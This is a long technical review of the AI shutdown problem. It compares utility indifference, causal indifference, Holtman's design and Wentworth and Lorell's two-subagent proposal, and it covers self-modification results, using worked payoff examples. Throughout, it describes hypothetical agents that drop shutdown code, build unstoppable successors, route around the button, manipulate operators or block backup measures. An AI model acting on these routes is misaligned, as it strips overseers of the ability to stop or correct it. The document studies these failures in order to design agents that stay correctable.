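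Armstrong had already accepted this consequence in 2015. An agent of this kind will sacrifice anything that it may value after the change for a tiny gain before it, and Armstrong called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it. Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids the building-site failure, though it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. The claim that it avoids the failure is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's proof, one step of which is that an agent about to adopt a new goal doesn't care about acts that affect only how well it will do on that goal. For an agent about to adopt the goal of shutting down safely, writing the code for the cranes is such an act, except that it also uses resources, which gives the agent a reason not to do it. Armstrong did think a small tweak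 might resolve the problem.

Armstrong and O'Rourke observe a related weakness, that their corrective reward isn't stable, since an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full reward the agent expects under the new goal, which they think would make the correction more stable and probably leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

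On the building site, the same change would give the agent a motive to write the code. Suppose f cancels only 99 per cent of the payoff under U_S. If the agent leaves the code out and somebody presses, it now gets −1000 + 100 + 990 = 90, which is 10 less than if nobody had pressed. If it writes the code, it gets 99.9 either way, so it will write the code if the chance of a press is above 1 per cent. But the same 10-point loss also gives it a reason to prevent the press. If it could rule out a press by giving up less than 0.1 points, it would do that instead and leave the code out. Cancelling less of U_S would strengthen both motives by the same amount.

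*Learning values versus indifference*, an online forum post, considers an AI that is unsure which of two goals is right and expects to find out from people. An ordinary learner has reason to preserve the learning process, because better information lets it serve the right goal. It also has reason to influence the answer, since one goal may be easier to satisfy. If the AI is compensated whenever its goal changes, it expects the same utility whatever it learns, so it has no reason to manipulate the learning process or to preserve it. The post also considers a compromise in which compensation evens out the two possible answers but leaves the value of learning intact, and reports that this idea has many problems and doesn't yet work.

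A looser reading of desideratum 5 would remove the contradiction. "Otherwise" could mean that the agent maximises U_N except for what it gives up to stay stoppable. Someone would then have to decide how much it may give up, and an agent that may give up any amount is no longer purely a U_N-maximiser before the press.

### Going round the button

In Soares and colleagues' model, the programmers always get a chance to press the shutdown button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* uses a series of small games to examine what happens when the agent can avoid giving them that chance.

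In these games, an AI system can take a safe job worth 1 or a risky project. To the people in charge, the project is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only they know which. Nine times out of ten, the system scores the project as they do. Otherwise, a programming error flips a sign, and the system scores the −50 project as +54. The games come from a wider argument about AI systems with mistaken reward functions, but here the sign error serves only to explain why a button is needed. The direct route to the project passes through a "button state", where people can order a shutdown, and the designers have hard-wired the system to obey that order. A detour also reaches the project but avoids the button.

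The system's compensation follows the naive version of utility indifference, which sets the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the system expects once it is at the button. That reward is 54 for a faulty system facing the harmful project. People order the system to take the safe job. If it goes to the button anyway, they order it to shut down.

In one game, taking the detour lowers the system's utility by 0.01. For a faulty system, the direct route is worth 54 and the detour 53.99, so it takes the direct route and shuts down when told to. Sound systems do the safe job, so the people average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. In the other game, the detour raises the system's utility by 0.01. The faulty system now prefers the detour, at 54.01, and the people never get to press the button. In one case out of twenty, the system is faulty and the project is harmful, and the people lose 50. With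 the same orders as before, their average drops to 0.9 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5, and no other orders could bring it above zero.

A change of 0.02 in the system's payoff therefore decides whether the shutdown button is any use. Soares and colleagues' more careful f would give the same result, because the agent would still rank its first acts by their value if nobody presses the button, which is 54 for the direct route and 54.01 for the detour. The paper adds that one can read the detour as a system removing its own actuators, the parts that carry out its actions, including the one that shuts it down. On that reading, the games also cover a system that builds a machine without a shutdown function, and the result is Theorem 6 again with an ε of 0.01.

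The obvious repair is to base the compensation on the value of avoiding shutdown altogether, which here means raising the reward for shutting down from 54 to 54.01. The direct route and the detour are then worth the same to a system that expects the order to come. But designers would have to know the value of every possible detour and keep the reward matched to the best one. Even then, passing the button and avoiding it would be exactly tied, which leaves the system's choice undefined. The paper leaves open the problem of finding a satisfactory version. Its list of desired properties for a shutdown module includes "some small incentive" for the system to keep the module, which exact indifference can't supply.

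These results leave room for utility indifference in some systems. *Human Control* restates the method in a model that separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and its subagents actually shut down. In this model, an agent can try to obey and fail, because something it built earlier won't stop. The paper then proves that utility indifference gives people an agent that shuts down when they ask, and that does them no harm on average, if four conditions hold:

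1. While the agent pursues its normal goal, people still ask for a shutdown whenever they would be better off with one.
2. Whatever the agent did first, it is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that people will ask for a shutdown and some chance that they won't.
4. Shutting the agent down never leaves people worse off than a neutral outcome.

The second condition fails on the building site. A chess program that runs on one computer and can only choose moves satisfies it, because no move alters the power switch. But when an agent writes the software for its own cranes, its first act determines whether the cranes can obey, and the method gives the agent no reason to preserve that ability.

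## What survives when an agent rewrites itself or builds a successor

An agent that can write software for its cranes can also write software for itself. It might replace its planning code with something faster, move to new hardware, or hand part of its work to a separate program. Each time, it has to choose which features of the old version to keep. As with any other choice, it predicts what would happen under each option and scores the results by its current goal, since it has no other goal to use.

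Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, uses Gandhi to illustrate why an agent would preserve its goals. Gandhi doesn't want to kill anyone, so he refuses a pill that would make him want to. He foresees that he would go on to kill people, and he judges that outcome by his current values, even though the later Gandhi would be content with the change. In the same way, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will refuse to have that goal changed.

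Suppose instead that the pill would only change Gandhi's handwriting. His values give him no reason to refuse it, and if it also cured a headache, he would take it. An agent's goal tends to pass from version to version because the agent checks each new version against that goal. Any other feature survives only if it serves the goal or if keeping it uses no resources.

This also affects which faults an agent will fix. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to overcome trouble with general relativity, weak poker play, or a tendency to crash on pictures of dolphins, because better general understanding would fix these. Better understanding doesn't correct a wrong goal, because by the AI's own standard nothing is wrong. Similarly, if an agent's goal gives no weight to a missing shutdown function, a smarter version of the agent will understand that the function is missing but have no reason to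 restore it.

### When rewriting is harmless, and to what

Omohundro argued informally that intelligent systems preserve their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and proved that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the decision rule or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent can make any change to itself at any time.

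In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1, the highest possible score, whatever happens on the board.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future by the utility function it will have by then. It submits the command, because every future then gets full marks.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it does to its code. All rewrites look equally good to it, so it may submit the command, or wreck its own circuits, for no reason at all.
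- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how the rewritten version would act. It foresees that a player content with any move would lose at chess, and it leaves the command alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that every later version of a realistic agent chooses actions exactly as good, by the original utility function, as those the original version would have chosen. This holds no matter how the agent breaks ties. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified.

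The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions rewrite it and what the rewrites will do, and that it starts with an optimal policy, not just a good one. It also assumes that the agent's utility function doesn't reward or punish rewriting as such, and that a rewrite affects the environment only through what the agent then does. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later version may contain terrible plans for other situations.

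Even when all of this holds, only the original goal is safe from the rewriting. Suppose the chess agent keeps a log of its reasoning for engineers to read, which takes a little thinking time away from the game. A version without the log would play slightly better chess and so score higher under the original utility function, so an optimal agent will remove the logging.

Everitt and colleagues list some useful features that a realistic agent might discard like this. One is exploration, since designers often make an agent try actions that look second-best so that it can discover mistakes in its picture of the world. This typically lowers the agent's expected utility, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. If designers arrange for the utility function to change as the agent learns from people, the agent may turn itself into one that doesn't learn. If they find a mistake in the function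 and want to correct it, the agent will resist for the same reason that it refused the bad rewrite.

The condition that the agent always chooses perfectly is unrealistic, and dropping it changes the result. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best one by up to a small amount ε. These agents discount the future, so that each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. After t steps of possible rewriting, the worst-case loss is

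ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9, the most an agent can expect to gain from any point onward is 10. If ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that, the worst-case loss is about 0.03 at step 11 and 1.7 at step 50, and it reaches the full 10 by step 67. The worst case grows with time because later losses are discounted more heavily. A loss of 10 that begins 66 steps from now has a discounted value today of just under 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may accept the rewrite that causes it.

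The loss doesn't grow over time for agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function. Tětek and colleagues also stress that their result is a worst case, and they assume that nobody corrects the agent. The result is still a particular problem for safety measures, even in agents that value them. Most of the benefit of a shutdown function comes from a button press that may be far in the future, when a discounting agent's small errors can do the most damage.

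### Three agents and their shutdown code

Arbital's entry on utility indifference uses the term "switch problem" for the problem of getting an agent to keep its shutdown function and leave the button alone. The simplest attempt is to take a finished agent and add a routine that suspends it to disk. This doesn't change the agent's goal, so the rest of its code keeps searching for ways to make paperclips. If the agent can predict that the routine will one day cut production, it will find that deleting the routine is one of those ways. It may also try to hide that the button no longer works.

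The difference between this agent and two others appears when each rewrites itself. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will press the shutdown button, the project is worth 100 if it runs to the end and nothing if the agent shuts down, and carrying the shutdown code into the new version lowers the payoff by 0.1. The indifferent agent has the adjusted payoffs of utility indifference. The willing agent scores the future by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. U_S is 0 for stopping and −1000 for carrying on.

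| Agent | Carries the code over | Leaves the code out |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown code added, goal unchanged | 94.9 | 100 |
| Indifferent to the press | 99.9 | 100 |
| Willing to stop when told | 94.9 | 45 |

The agent with the unchanged goal would give up almost 5 to get rid of the code, even if copying it caused no loss. The indifferent agent loses only the 0.1 from copying, so it has no preference about the code itself. The willing agent would give up about 50 to keep the code, and would write a new routine if a disk failure wiped out the old one. But it would also give up about 5 to make sure that nobody pressed the button.

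The entry describes the problem with the added routine as a mismatch between code and goal. Where an agent's code suits its explicit goal, the agent has no reason to change it. If a programmer adds something that works against the goal, the agent has a reason to remove it and will do so once it can edit its own code.

### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

A property is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would approve of a successor that has it. It is reflectively stable if such an agent would approve *only* of successors that have it. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough.

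Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan that it expects to score at least 80. It expects building another satisficer to score 85, so it approves. It also approves building a maximiser, which always takes the best plan available, because it expects that to score 100. Satisficing is therefore consistent but not stable. Wanting only paperclips is stable, because a paperclip maximiser would expect fewer paperclips if it built a successor with other aims.

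Over many generations, a satisficer or one of its successors may build a maximiser. The line of successors then doesn't return to satisficers, because a maximiser ordinarily has no reason to build one. In the earlier calculation with fifty redesigns, lost shutdown code stayed lost for a similar reason.

Of the three agents in the table, the one with added code and an unchanged goal fails even the consistency test, because it prefers a successor that can't shut down. For the willing agent, shutting down on command is stable as long as the loss from keeping the code stays below about 50. The indifferent agent, like the satisficer, will approve whichever successor is easiest to build, whether or not it can be stopped.

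Armstrong described indifference in these terms in a comment on another writer's online post, *A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to*. In the post's design, a program draws a random number between 0 and 10^100, and the off-switch is defective only if the number is zero. The program scrambles the number in a way that takes a lot of computing to undo, erases the original, and gives the scrambled version to the agent and the switch. The agent gets its normal utility if the number was zero, and next to nothing otherwise. It therefore plans for the case in which the switch doesn't work, and has no reason to stop anyone from pressing it. When someone presses it, the switch unscrambles the number and, because the number is almost certainly not zero, terminates the agent.

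The post's author suggested paying the agent a tiny reward for terminating itself early when the number wasn't zero. Armstrong replied that an agent that was almost sure the number wasn't zero might first create a subagent to pursue the normal goal, just in case, and then terminate itself. He wrote that the design, "like most indifference designs, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable". The author agreed and proposed giving the agent nothing in the zero case if it had terminated itself. Armstrong thought this might help, but pointed out that the agent could still build such subagents without directly hurting itself. The author added the objection to the post's list of flaws, and later added a note at the top saying the post no longer deserved attention.

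Armstrong's remark in a comment thread isn't a proof, and he didn't go through the designs to back up "most". But the problem comes from the formula's structure, not from the random number. The formula rewards or penalises one agent for what happens to that agent, and it has no term for whether people can stop anything the agent has built. Soares and colleagues prove the same result for the version they analysed, in their Theorem 6.

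### A payoff that has to change as the agent learns

An agent that acts over months keeps learning, so its compensation for shutting down has to be updated as it learns. The discussion under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong's online post about the 2010 proposal, includes an example. An AI is sitting next to explosives and doesn't know whether a backup copy of it exists. It values every outcome at 2, except for blowing up without a backup, which it values at 0. If the two cases are equally likely, an explosion is worth 1 on average, so the designers add 1 to both explosion outcomes. An explosion is now worth 3 with a backup and 1 without, for an average of 2, and the AI is indifferent between exploding and surviving. Then it learns that there is no backup. An explosion is now worth 1 and survival is worth 2, so the AI has a reason to prevent the explosion.

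The Arbital entry uses θ for a version of the adjustment term f that updates in response to such news. The entry credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with an argument showing that this fails however designers handle the future values of θ.

The agent could judge all its plans by today's θ, even though it will use a different one tomorrow. Suppose it will learn tomorrow whether it has won a contract. Its project will be worth 150 if it wins and 50 if it loses, with equal chances, so today it expects 100. If shutting down scores 0 under U_S, today's θ is 100. After a win, θ will rise to 150, and the agent will do nothing to avoid a press of the shutdown button. By today's θ, that is a mistake, since a press would replace 150 with 100. After a loss, θ will fall to 50, and the agent will do nothing to bring about a press, even though a press would be worth 100 by today's θ.

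The agent can therefore gain by rewriting itself today so that θ stays at 100. With a 10 per cent chance of a press either way, leaving θ free to change gives an expected utility of

0.5 × (0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 100) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100) = 100.

If the rewritten agent can control the button without giving anything up, it prevents a press after a win and causes one after a loss. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 = 125. The agent would give up as much as 25 to remove the feature meant to keep it indifferent. It would still have a reason to maintain its shutdown code, but it would also try to control the button again.

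A commenter on Armstrong's post made an early form of this point, arguing that a utility function that changes with every new fact is inconsistent over time, so others can exploit the agent by trading with it before and after the change. The commenter said a self-improving AI would remove such a function at its next rewrite. Another commenter replied that the agent could instead have a single permanent function, with one clause for when people have pressed the button and one for when they haven't, and that it would preserve this function like any other goal.

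Designers can make the function permanent by writing the rule for recalculating θ into it. The agent then values tomorrow's outcomes by tomorrow's θ, so its goals don't conflict with those of its later selves. But it also expects θ to rise to make up for any damage to its shutdown code, as f did on the building site, so it drops the code as soon as doing so saves any effort.

### Armstrong's changing expectations

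Armstrong considered self-improvement from the start. The 2010 paper treats indifference as a filter that turns a utility function into an adjusted one. Filtering a function twice has the same effect as filtering it once, because the first pass leaves nothing to correct. This suggests testing any new utility function the AI adopts by running it through the filter and checking whether it comes out unchanged. Armstrong thought an AI would find it hard to drop the filter and fool people about it if the filter were in one central place in the code and easy to verify.

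It seemed evident to Armstrong that an AI with a filtered utility function would replace it only with another filtered one, unless it had some special reason not to, such as a rival who had sworn to blow up AIs with filters. But the paper's next sentence warns that this assumption is "not automatically true". An AI might also leave the filter in place but make it pointless. The filter adjusts utility only in futures where the chance event connected to the explosives happens, so the AI could raise the value it puts on defecting in futures where the event doesn't happen.

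In 2010, Armstrong expected AIs with the filter to build only AIs with the filter, which amounts to saying that indifference is reflectively stable. By 2015, he had backed away from this, conceding in a footnote to his paper on value selection that an indifferent agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values. The later comment about the probabilistic off-switch goes further, stating that most indifference designs are not reflectively stable.

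Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version avoids their building-site failure, which doesn't fit this sequence. Armstrong co-wrote their paper, and the two papers were written for workshops at the same conference and cite each other. But Armstrong's footnote cites theirs for the failure without claiming that his version is exempt. Soares and colleagues were citing a paper that had not yet come out, so they may have been thinking of a different draft, or of the small tweak that Armstrong hoped would solve the problem. The published version contains no tweak, and its proofs suggest that it isn't exempt, so the footnote is more reliable.

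The papers do agree that an indifferent agent can make bad gambles. It might put all its resources into a factory that will take two years to pay off, even though it knows people will almost certainly switch it off next month. An agent that plans as if it will still be running in two years also has no reason to keep shutdown code, so it is hard to see how a design could have one flaw without the other.

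Part of the 2010 expectation can still be defended. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has a slight reason not to build a successor that would fight over it, because on that assumption fighting is wasted effort. So a line of indifferent agents may well go on leaving the button alone. But a successor that isn't connected to the button wastes no effort on fighting either, and it is easier to build than one that stops when people press it.

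## Making the agent plan for both button states

A utility-indifferent agent neglects its shutdown code and can also have a reason to interfere with the button. Soares and colleagues showed this using an example with a coin and a tiny mechanical arm.

Under the agent's normal goal, U_N, a coin landing heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. A utility-indifferent agent ranks its first acts by the U_N it expects *in the cases where the button stays unpressed*. If it only watches, that expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 units of U_N to do so.

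The arm moves the bad outcome into the pressed case, where the compensation makes up for it. It doesn't make heads any more likely. The agent still won't give up anything just to make a press more or less likely, but it cares which outcomes coincide with a press. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news". An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button for it. If people tend to shut the agent down after a great success, it has a motive to change that tendency.

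Holtman reproduced the problem in the simulated car factory. The agent can gamble one step's production, making 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses, and an arm presses the button after a loss. Without a correction for the button, the agent gambles when its chance of winning is 70 per cent but not when it is 60 per cent. With Soares and colleagues' correction, it gambles even at 30 per cent, the lowest chance Holtman tried.

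### Forcing the button's state

Soares and colleagues suggested replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning as a possible fix. For example, a high barometer reading is good evidence of a dry afternoon, but holding the needle up with a finger won't keep the rain away. An agent that reasons conditionally considers the afternoons when the needle happens to be high, while one that reasons counterfactually considers what the afternoon would be like if something from outside forced the needle up.

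An agent that reasons in the second way imagines something forcing the button to stay up, written do(unpressed). The coin still lands tails half the time, so the agent's expectation stays at 5, minus whatever value it loses by building the arm, and it has no reason to build one.

Causal indifference turns this into a design for the whole agent. *Human Control*, by Carey and Everitt, credits it to Jessica Taylor (2016). Before anyone can press the button, the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

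q × E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)]

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Once the time for pressing has passed, the agent looks at the button and follows the matching goal.

Taylor also described a way to build this with a three-sided die. With a tiny probability, a hidden mechanism jams the button so that nobody can press it, and with the same probability, another mechanism presses it automatically. Otherwise people decide whether to press it, as usual. The agent's utility function counts only the two rare cases. No physical force, bribe or argument affects the button in those cases, so the agent gains nothing by trying to influence it.

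With the same payoffs as before, this agent does have a reason to write the shutdown code for its cranes.

| | Leave the code out | Write the code |
|---|---|---|
| U_N with the button forced off | 100 | 99.9 |
| U_S with the button forced on | −1000 | 0 |
| Value to the agent if q = 0.5 | −450 | 49.95 |
| Value to the agent if q = 0.99 | 89 | 98.9 |
| Value to the agent if q = 0.99999 | 99.99 | 99.90 |

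The agent writes the code as long as 1000 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.1 × q, which holds for any q below about 0.9999. The weight 1 − q replaces p, the chance of a press, in the upkeep formula. An agent can lower p by distracting the programmers, but its designers have fixed 1 − q, so it prepares for a press without trying to prevent one.

The designers have to choose q, which determines how much the agent will give up to stay stoppable. To avert a loss of L under U_S, it will give up as much as L × (1 − q) / q of U_N. With a loss of 1000 and q at 0.99, that is about 10. With q at 0.5, it is 1000, so the agent would abandon its whole project, worth 100, rather than leave the cranes unstoppable. As q approaches 1, the design turns back into a variant of utility indifference. Taylor also expected the agent to gather resources early and put off important decisions until it had seen whether the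 button was pressed, because it might have to serve either goal.

*Human Control* proves that causal indifference works under a weaker condition than utility indifference. Utility indifference requires that the agent can still obey a shutdown command no matter what it did earlier, while causal indifference requires only that some course of action leaves the agent able to obey. A causally indifferent agent has a reason to choose that course, so it will avoid building sub-agents that ignore a shutdown command.

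### Keeping the response but losing the channel

Shutdown depends on a response and a channel. The response is what the agent and its machines do once a button press registers. The channel is everything needed for a well-judged press to register, including a button within reach, a working wire, and operators who are alive and know what the agent is doing.

Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to preserve the response to a button press, but not the whole channel, which includes people's access to the button. When the agent plans for a press, it assumes the button is pressed whether or not anyone can reach it. If its new warehouse has a wall that blocks the way to the button, the cranes still halt when the agent assumes a press, so it has no reason to move the wall.

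How much of the wiring the agent protects depends on where the designers force the state. If they force it at the button, the agent needs a working wire from the button to its computer to know which goal to follow. *stop buttons and causal graphs*, an online post about a similar design, predicts that the agent will accept a small penalty to learn the button's state or to fix a circuit breaker. But the agent will ignore a hand moving towards the button, and it won't avoid standing on a button left on the floor. If the designers instead force the signal that arrives at the computer, the agent doesn't need the wire either.

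Another causal design fails in the opposite way. In *Stop button*, also an online post, the agent's utility depends on whether people would press the button if they wanted to. The agent has a reason to keep those people alive, because a dead person can't reveal a wish to press it. It may even help them press the button. But if the agent has already started a plan that other machines are carrying out, it has no incentive to connect that plan to the button.

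People's judgement is also part of the channel, and *Human Control* gives an example in which a causally indifferent agent damages it. The operator wants the agent shut down half the time, and always asks for shutdown when they want it, unless the agent has manipulated them. A manipulated operator may fail to ask. Manipulation happens to raise the agent's score on its ordinary goal, so the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys any request it receives. People get an average utility of −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down at the start would have given them 0.

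The agent in this example isn't trying to avoid shutdown. A chatbot scored on conversation length could do the same thing if the flattery that kept users talking also made them worse at noticing when to stop. Causal indifference removes the agent's motive to influence the shutdown request, but the agent may still influence it by accident because it has no reason to avoid doing so.

In 2023, *Human Control* concluded that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system reason to accept correction across plausible toy examples. The paper's own algorithm requires the agent to obey and to keep people vigilant, meaning they ask for a shutdown whenever it would leave them better off. The agent would need to know what people value to apply that rule directly. Designers who could specify those values would have much less need for a shutdown button.

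### Bad bets and backup measures

Taylor identified two failures in causal indifference, both of which come from treating the button's state as unrelated to what people do.

Planning for both button states leads the agent to make bad bets. Suppose an engineer is about to push a working button, and someone offers the agent a bet. The agent wins one paperclip if the engineer pushes and the button stays up, and loses a thousand if the button goes down. In the agent's planning, it wins a paperclip if the button is forced off and loses a thousand if the button is forced on, but U_S doesn't count paperclips, so it ignores the loss. The agent therefore accepts the bet, although anyone watching the engineer can see that it will lose.

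Besides gambling, this affects how the agent prepares for shutdown. A sensible machine operator who sees someone reaching for the stop button puts down the load and doesn't start another. A causally indifferent agent gives a press the same weight, 1 − q, whether the engineer's hand is on the button or the building is empty, so it always prepares for shutdown but can't prepare more when shutdown is near.

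The other failure is more dangerous. If people push the button and it doesn't go down, they will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. That would reduce U_N, which the agent cares about exactly when the button stays up. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people will push the button, and that if it fails they will destroy a project worth 100. With the button forced to stay up, the agent expects to lose 10, so it would give up nearly that much to stop people from using the bombs, for example by manipulating them psychologically. Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but thought this brittle and unrealistic.

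An agent can maintain its response to one safety measure and still have a reason to disable the backups. The button works in nearly every real case, but the agent plans for a case in which it doesn't, and it takes its precautions against real people.

### Holtman's agent

Holtman keeps the compensation, the value of the normal goal minus the value of the new one, but has the agent calculate both values from the moment of the press. Soares and colleagues have the agent calculate them from one step earlier, using only the cases in which the press did or didn't happen, which is what made the arm worth building.

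In the simulations, this agent never lobbies to change the time of the press, however effective lobbying would be. It also judges the coin-and-arm gamble by the odds alone, refusing at 40 per cent and accepting at 60. But it doesn't mind that the gamble includes the arm, so when it accepts at 60 per cent and loses, it still causes a press. Holtman's remedy is to ensure that building an arm takes real resources, so that an agent that can gamble without an arm will not build one.

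Like other indifferent agents, Holtman's agent invests almost exactly as if the button would not be pressed. In the last step before the press, it will stop production to build a faster petrol-car line that it will never use.

The agent still has a reason to protect its reward function, including the part that applies only after a press. Suppose that when the button is pressed, carrying on would be worth 100 and the new goal can earn 20. The compensation is 100 − 20 = 80, so the total is 100. Now suppose the agent had earlier replaced its post-press goal with a faulty one, so that its later behaviour earns only 5 by the original standard. The formula still subtracts the 20 that an agent with the correct goal would have earned, so the total is 5 + 80 = 85. If there is any chance of a press, the replacement lowers the agent's expected utility.

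If the electric-car line is wrecked, by contrast, even an agent with the correct goal could earn only 5 after the button is pressed. The formula then subtracts 5 instead of 20, so the total is still 100. The agent therefore guards its goal but lets the equipment for carrying it out decay.

In one simulation, the agent can change how many points petrol cars will earn after the button press. It is indifferent to a change that would make them earn 0.5 points, because its later self would still build electric cars, which earn 1 point. It refuses a change to 1 point, which would make the two equally good. Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues' result is partly due to their model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. An agent in such a model has no reason to protect its utility function.

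To protect the equipment as well, Holtman adds a penalty. At each step before the press, the agent loses 10,000 points if it could earn fewer than 5 by switching to the post-press goal now. The penalty also applies in the imagined future used to calculate the compensation, so the agent can't avoid it by causing the button to be pressed sooner. With the penalty, the agent gives up one petrol car to save the electric-car line. It also builds a second petrol-car line that stops when signalled rather than one that never stops, if both cost the same, whereas without the penalty it has no preference between them.

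Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the compensation and leaving out the penalty. The agent built the stoppable line, but it also began to lobby for the button to be pressed later. The same trade-off appeared in the building site example when the adjustment cancelled only part of the payoff under U_S.

Holtman's proof that the agent behaves as intended has three conditions:

1. The agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged, and it takes that action. The same must hold for agents that have only the normal goal or only the post-press goal.
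2. The reward functions don't depend on which reward function the agent contains.
3. The rest of the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent contains.

The agent can gain by breaking the last condition. It can build a device that detects an agent with only the post-press goal and sabotages that agent's electric-car production. The real agent has the full reward function, so the device never goes off. But the device lowers the imagined earnings that the formula subtracts, which makes a press more profitable, so the agent starts lobbying for an early one. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. A revised formula, which compares two versions of the agent that look identical from outside, prevents it and needs only a version of the first condition.

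The formal proof supports only part of Holtman's claim to have met all of Soares and colleagues' desiderata. It shows that the agent follows its normal goal, including the penalty, before the button is pressed and the new goal afterward. Whether the agent leaves the button alone still depends on giving it a strong disincentive to tamper. The claim that its sub-agents can be stopped rests on the simulations and on the agent's own interest in controlling what it builds.

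Commenters disputed the point about sub-agents in the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, an online post by Wentworth and Lorell (2024) that offers a rival design. A critic argued that Holtman's agent, at least without the penalty, would actively prefer successors that ignore the button. A defender pointed to the simulation, in which the agent has no preference. They didn't settle the matter, but the wiring seems to explain why they disagreed.

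In Holtman's simulation, the second line stops when the *main agent* sends a signal. The agent plans for a future in which it keeps its normal goal and never sends that signal, so the stop function loses it no points. In the critic's example, a machine responds to the button directly. People still press the button in the agent's imagined future, and the machine then switches from petrol cars to electric ones, which score half as much under the normal goal. An agent without the penalty therefore prefers a machine that ignores the button. The penalty should reverse this preference, because a petrol line that never stops keeps losing points under the post-press goal.

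The penalty doesn't protect the channel, though, because it depends on how well the agent could do *after* switching goals, which stays the same even if people can't reach the button.

### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell divide the planning between two subagents inside one AI. One maximises U_N and reasons as if something outside the world will keep the button up. The other maximises U_S and reasons as if something outside the world will push it down. Both must agree on every action, or the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

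In the crane example, doing nothing, the default action, might be worth 0 to the first subagent and −10 to the second, perhaps because it leaves a half-built site in a dangerous state. Leaving out the shutdown code is worth 100 to the first and −1000 to the second, so the second vetoes it. Writing the code is worth 99.9 to the first and 0 to the second, so both prefer it to the default. Under causal indifference, a large enough gain in U_N can outweigh any loss in U_S. Here, no gain to the first subagent can leave the second worse off than under the default, though the two can still bargain above that level.

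The subagents also agree on who takes control once the button's state is known. Each is certain of a different state, so each readily agrees to hand over all control if it turns out to be wrong. If people press the button, the AI then follows U_S. Neither subagent has a reason to influence the button, since both treat its state as unaffected by any action. Wentworth and Lorell were least confident of this claim, because bets with outsiders who reason normally might give the AI a motive to influence the button. For a button that people can press at any time, they suggest one subagent for each possible moment of the first press and one for no press at all.

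They acknowledge that the proposal isn't designed to make the agent maintain the button or its operators. If the AI's work happened to kill the operators, neither subagent would particularly care. A commenter on the post asked whether the second subagent would veto removing the button, and was told that it wouldn't.

The subagents do want an accurate reading of the button, because each has bet everything on its state. A commenter concluded that both would therefore like to put the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people inside, since people can cut wires or stand between the button and a camera. An AI could devote a lot of resources to keeping a shutdown button in perfect condition and still make it useless by keeping away the people who might need to press it.

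The design has other gaps. The subagents must agree with each other, and with people, on what counts as a press. Nothing yet stops one of them from escaping the arrangement and acting alone. If doing nothing is already the best outcome for the second subagent, it will veto everything. A veto may also block sensible investments. One commenter described an action that loses 1 now and gains 10 at every later step. A subagent certain of shutdown at the next step expects only the loss. The reply was that this depends on how the designers write U_S, which need not count such losses.

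Like Taylor's design, this one makes bad bets because it treats the button as independent of the person pushing it. One possible patch in Wentworth and Lorell's discussion is a third subagent with realistic beliefs, which would bet against the other two and correct the AI's overall odds. Nobody in the discussion could say whether that would bring back the motive to influence the button.

### Why the bad bets are hard to remove

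*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* presents a more general method, suggested by Chris Olah, for making an agent ignore one way its actions have effects. A commenter on the post asked for an agent that would also notice signs of a coming shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. The commenter added that if this was impossible, it would be good to find out.

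*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, another online post, shows that one natural version of the request is impossible. It starts from two conditions on an agent with a utility function U:

- *Sane pure bets.* If two acts lead to the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- *Weak indifference.* If one act has higher expected U than another when a press happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that act, even if the two acts lead to different chances of a press.

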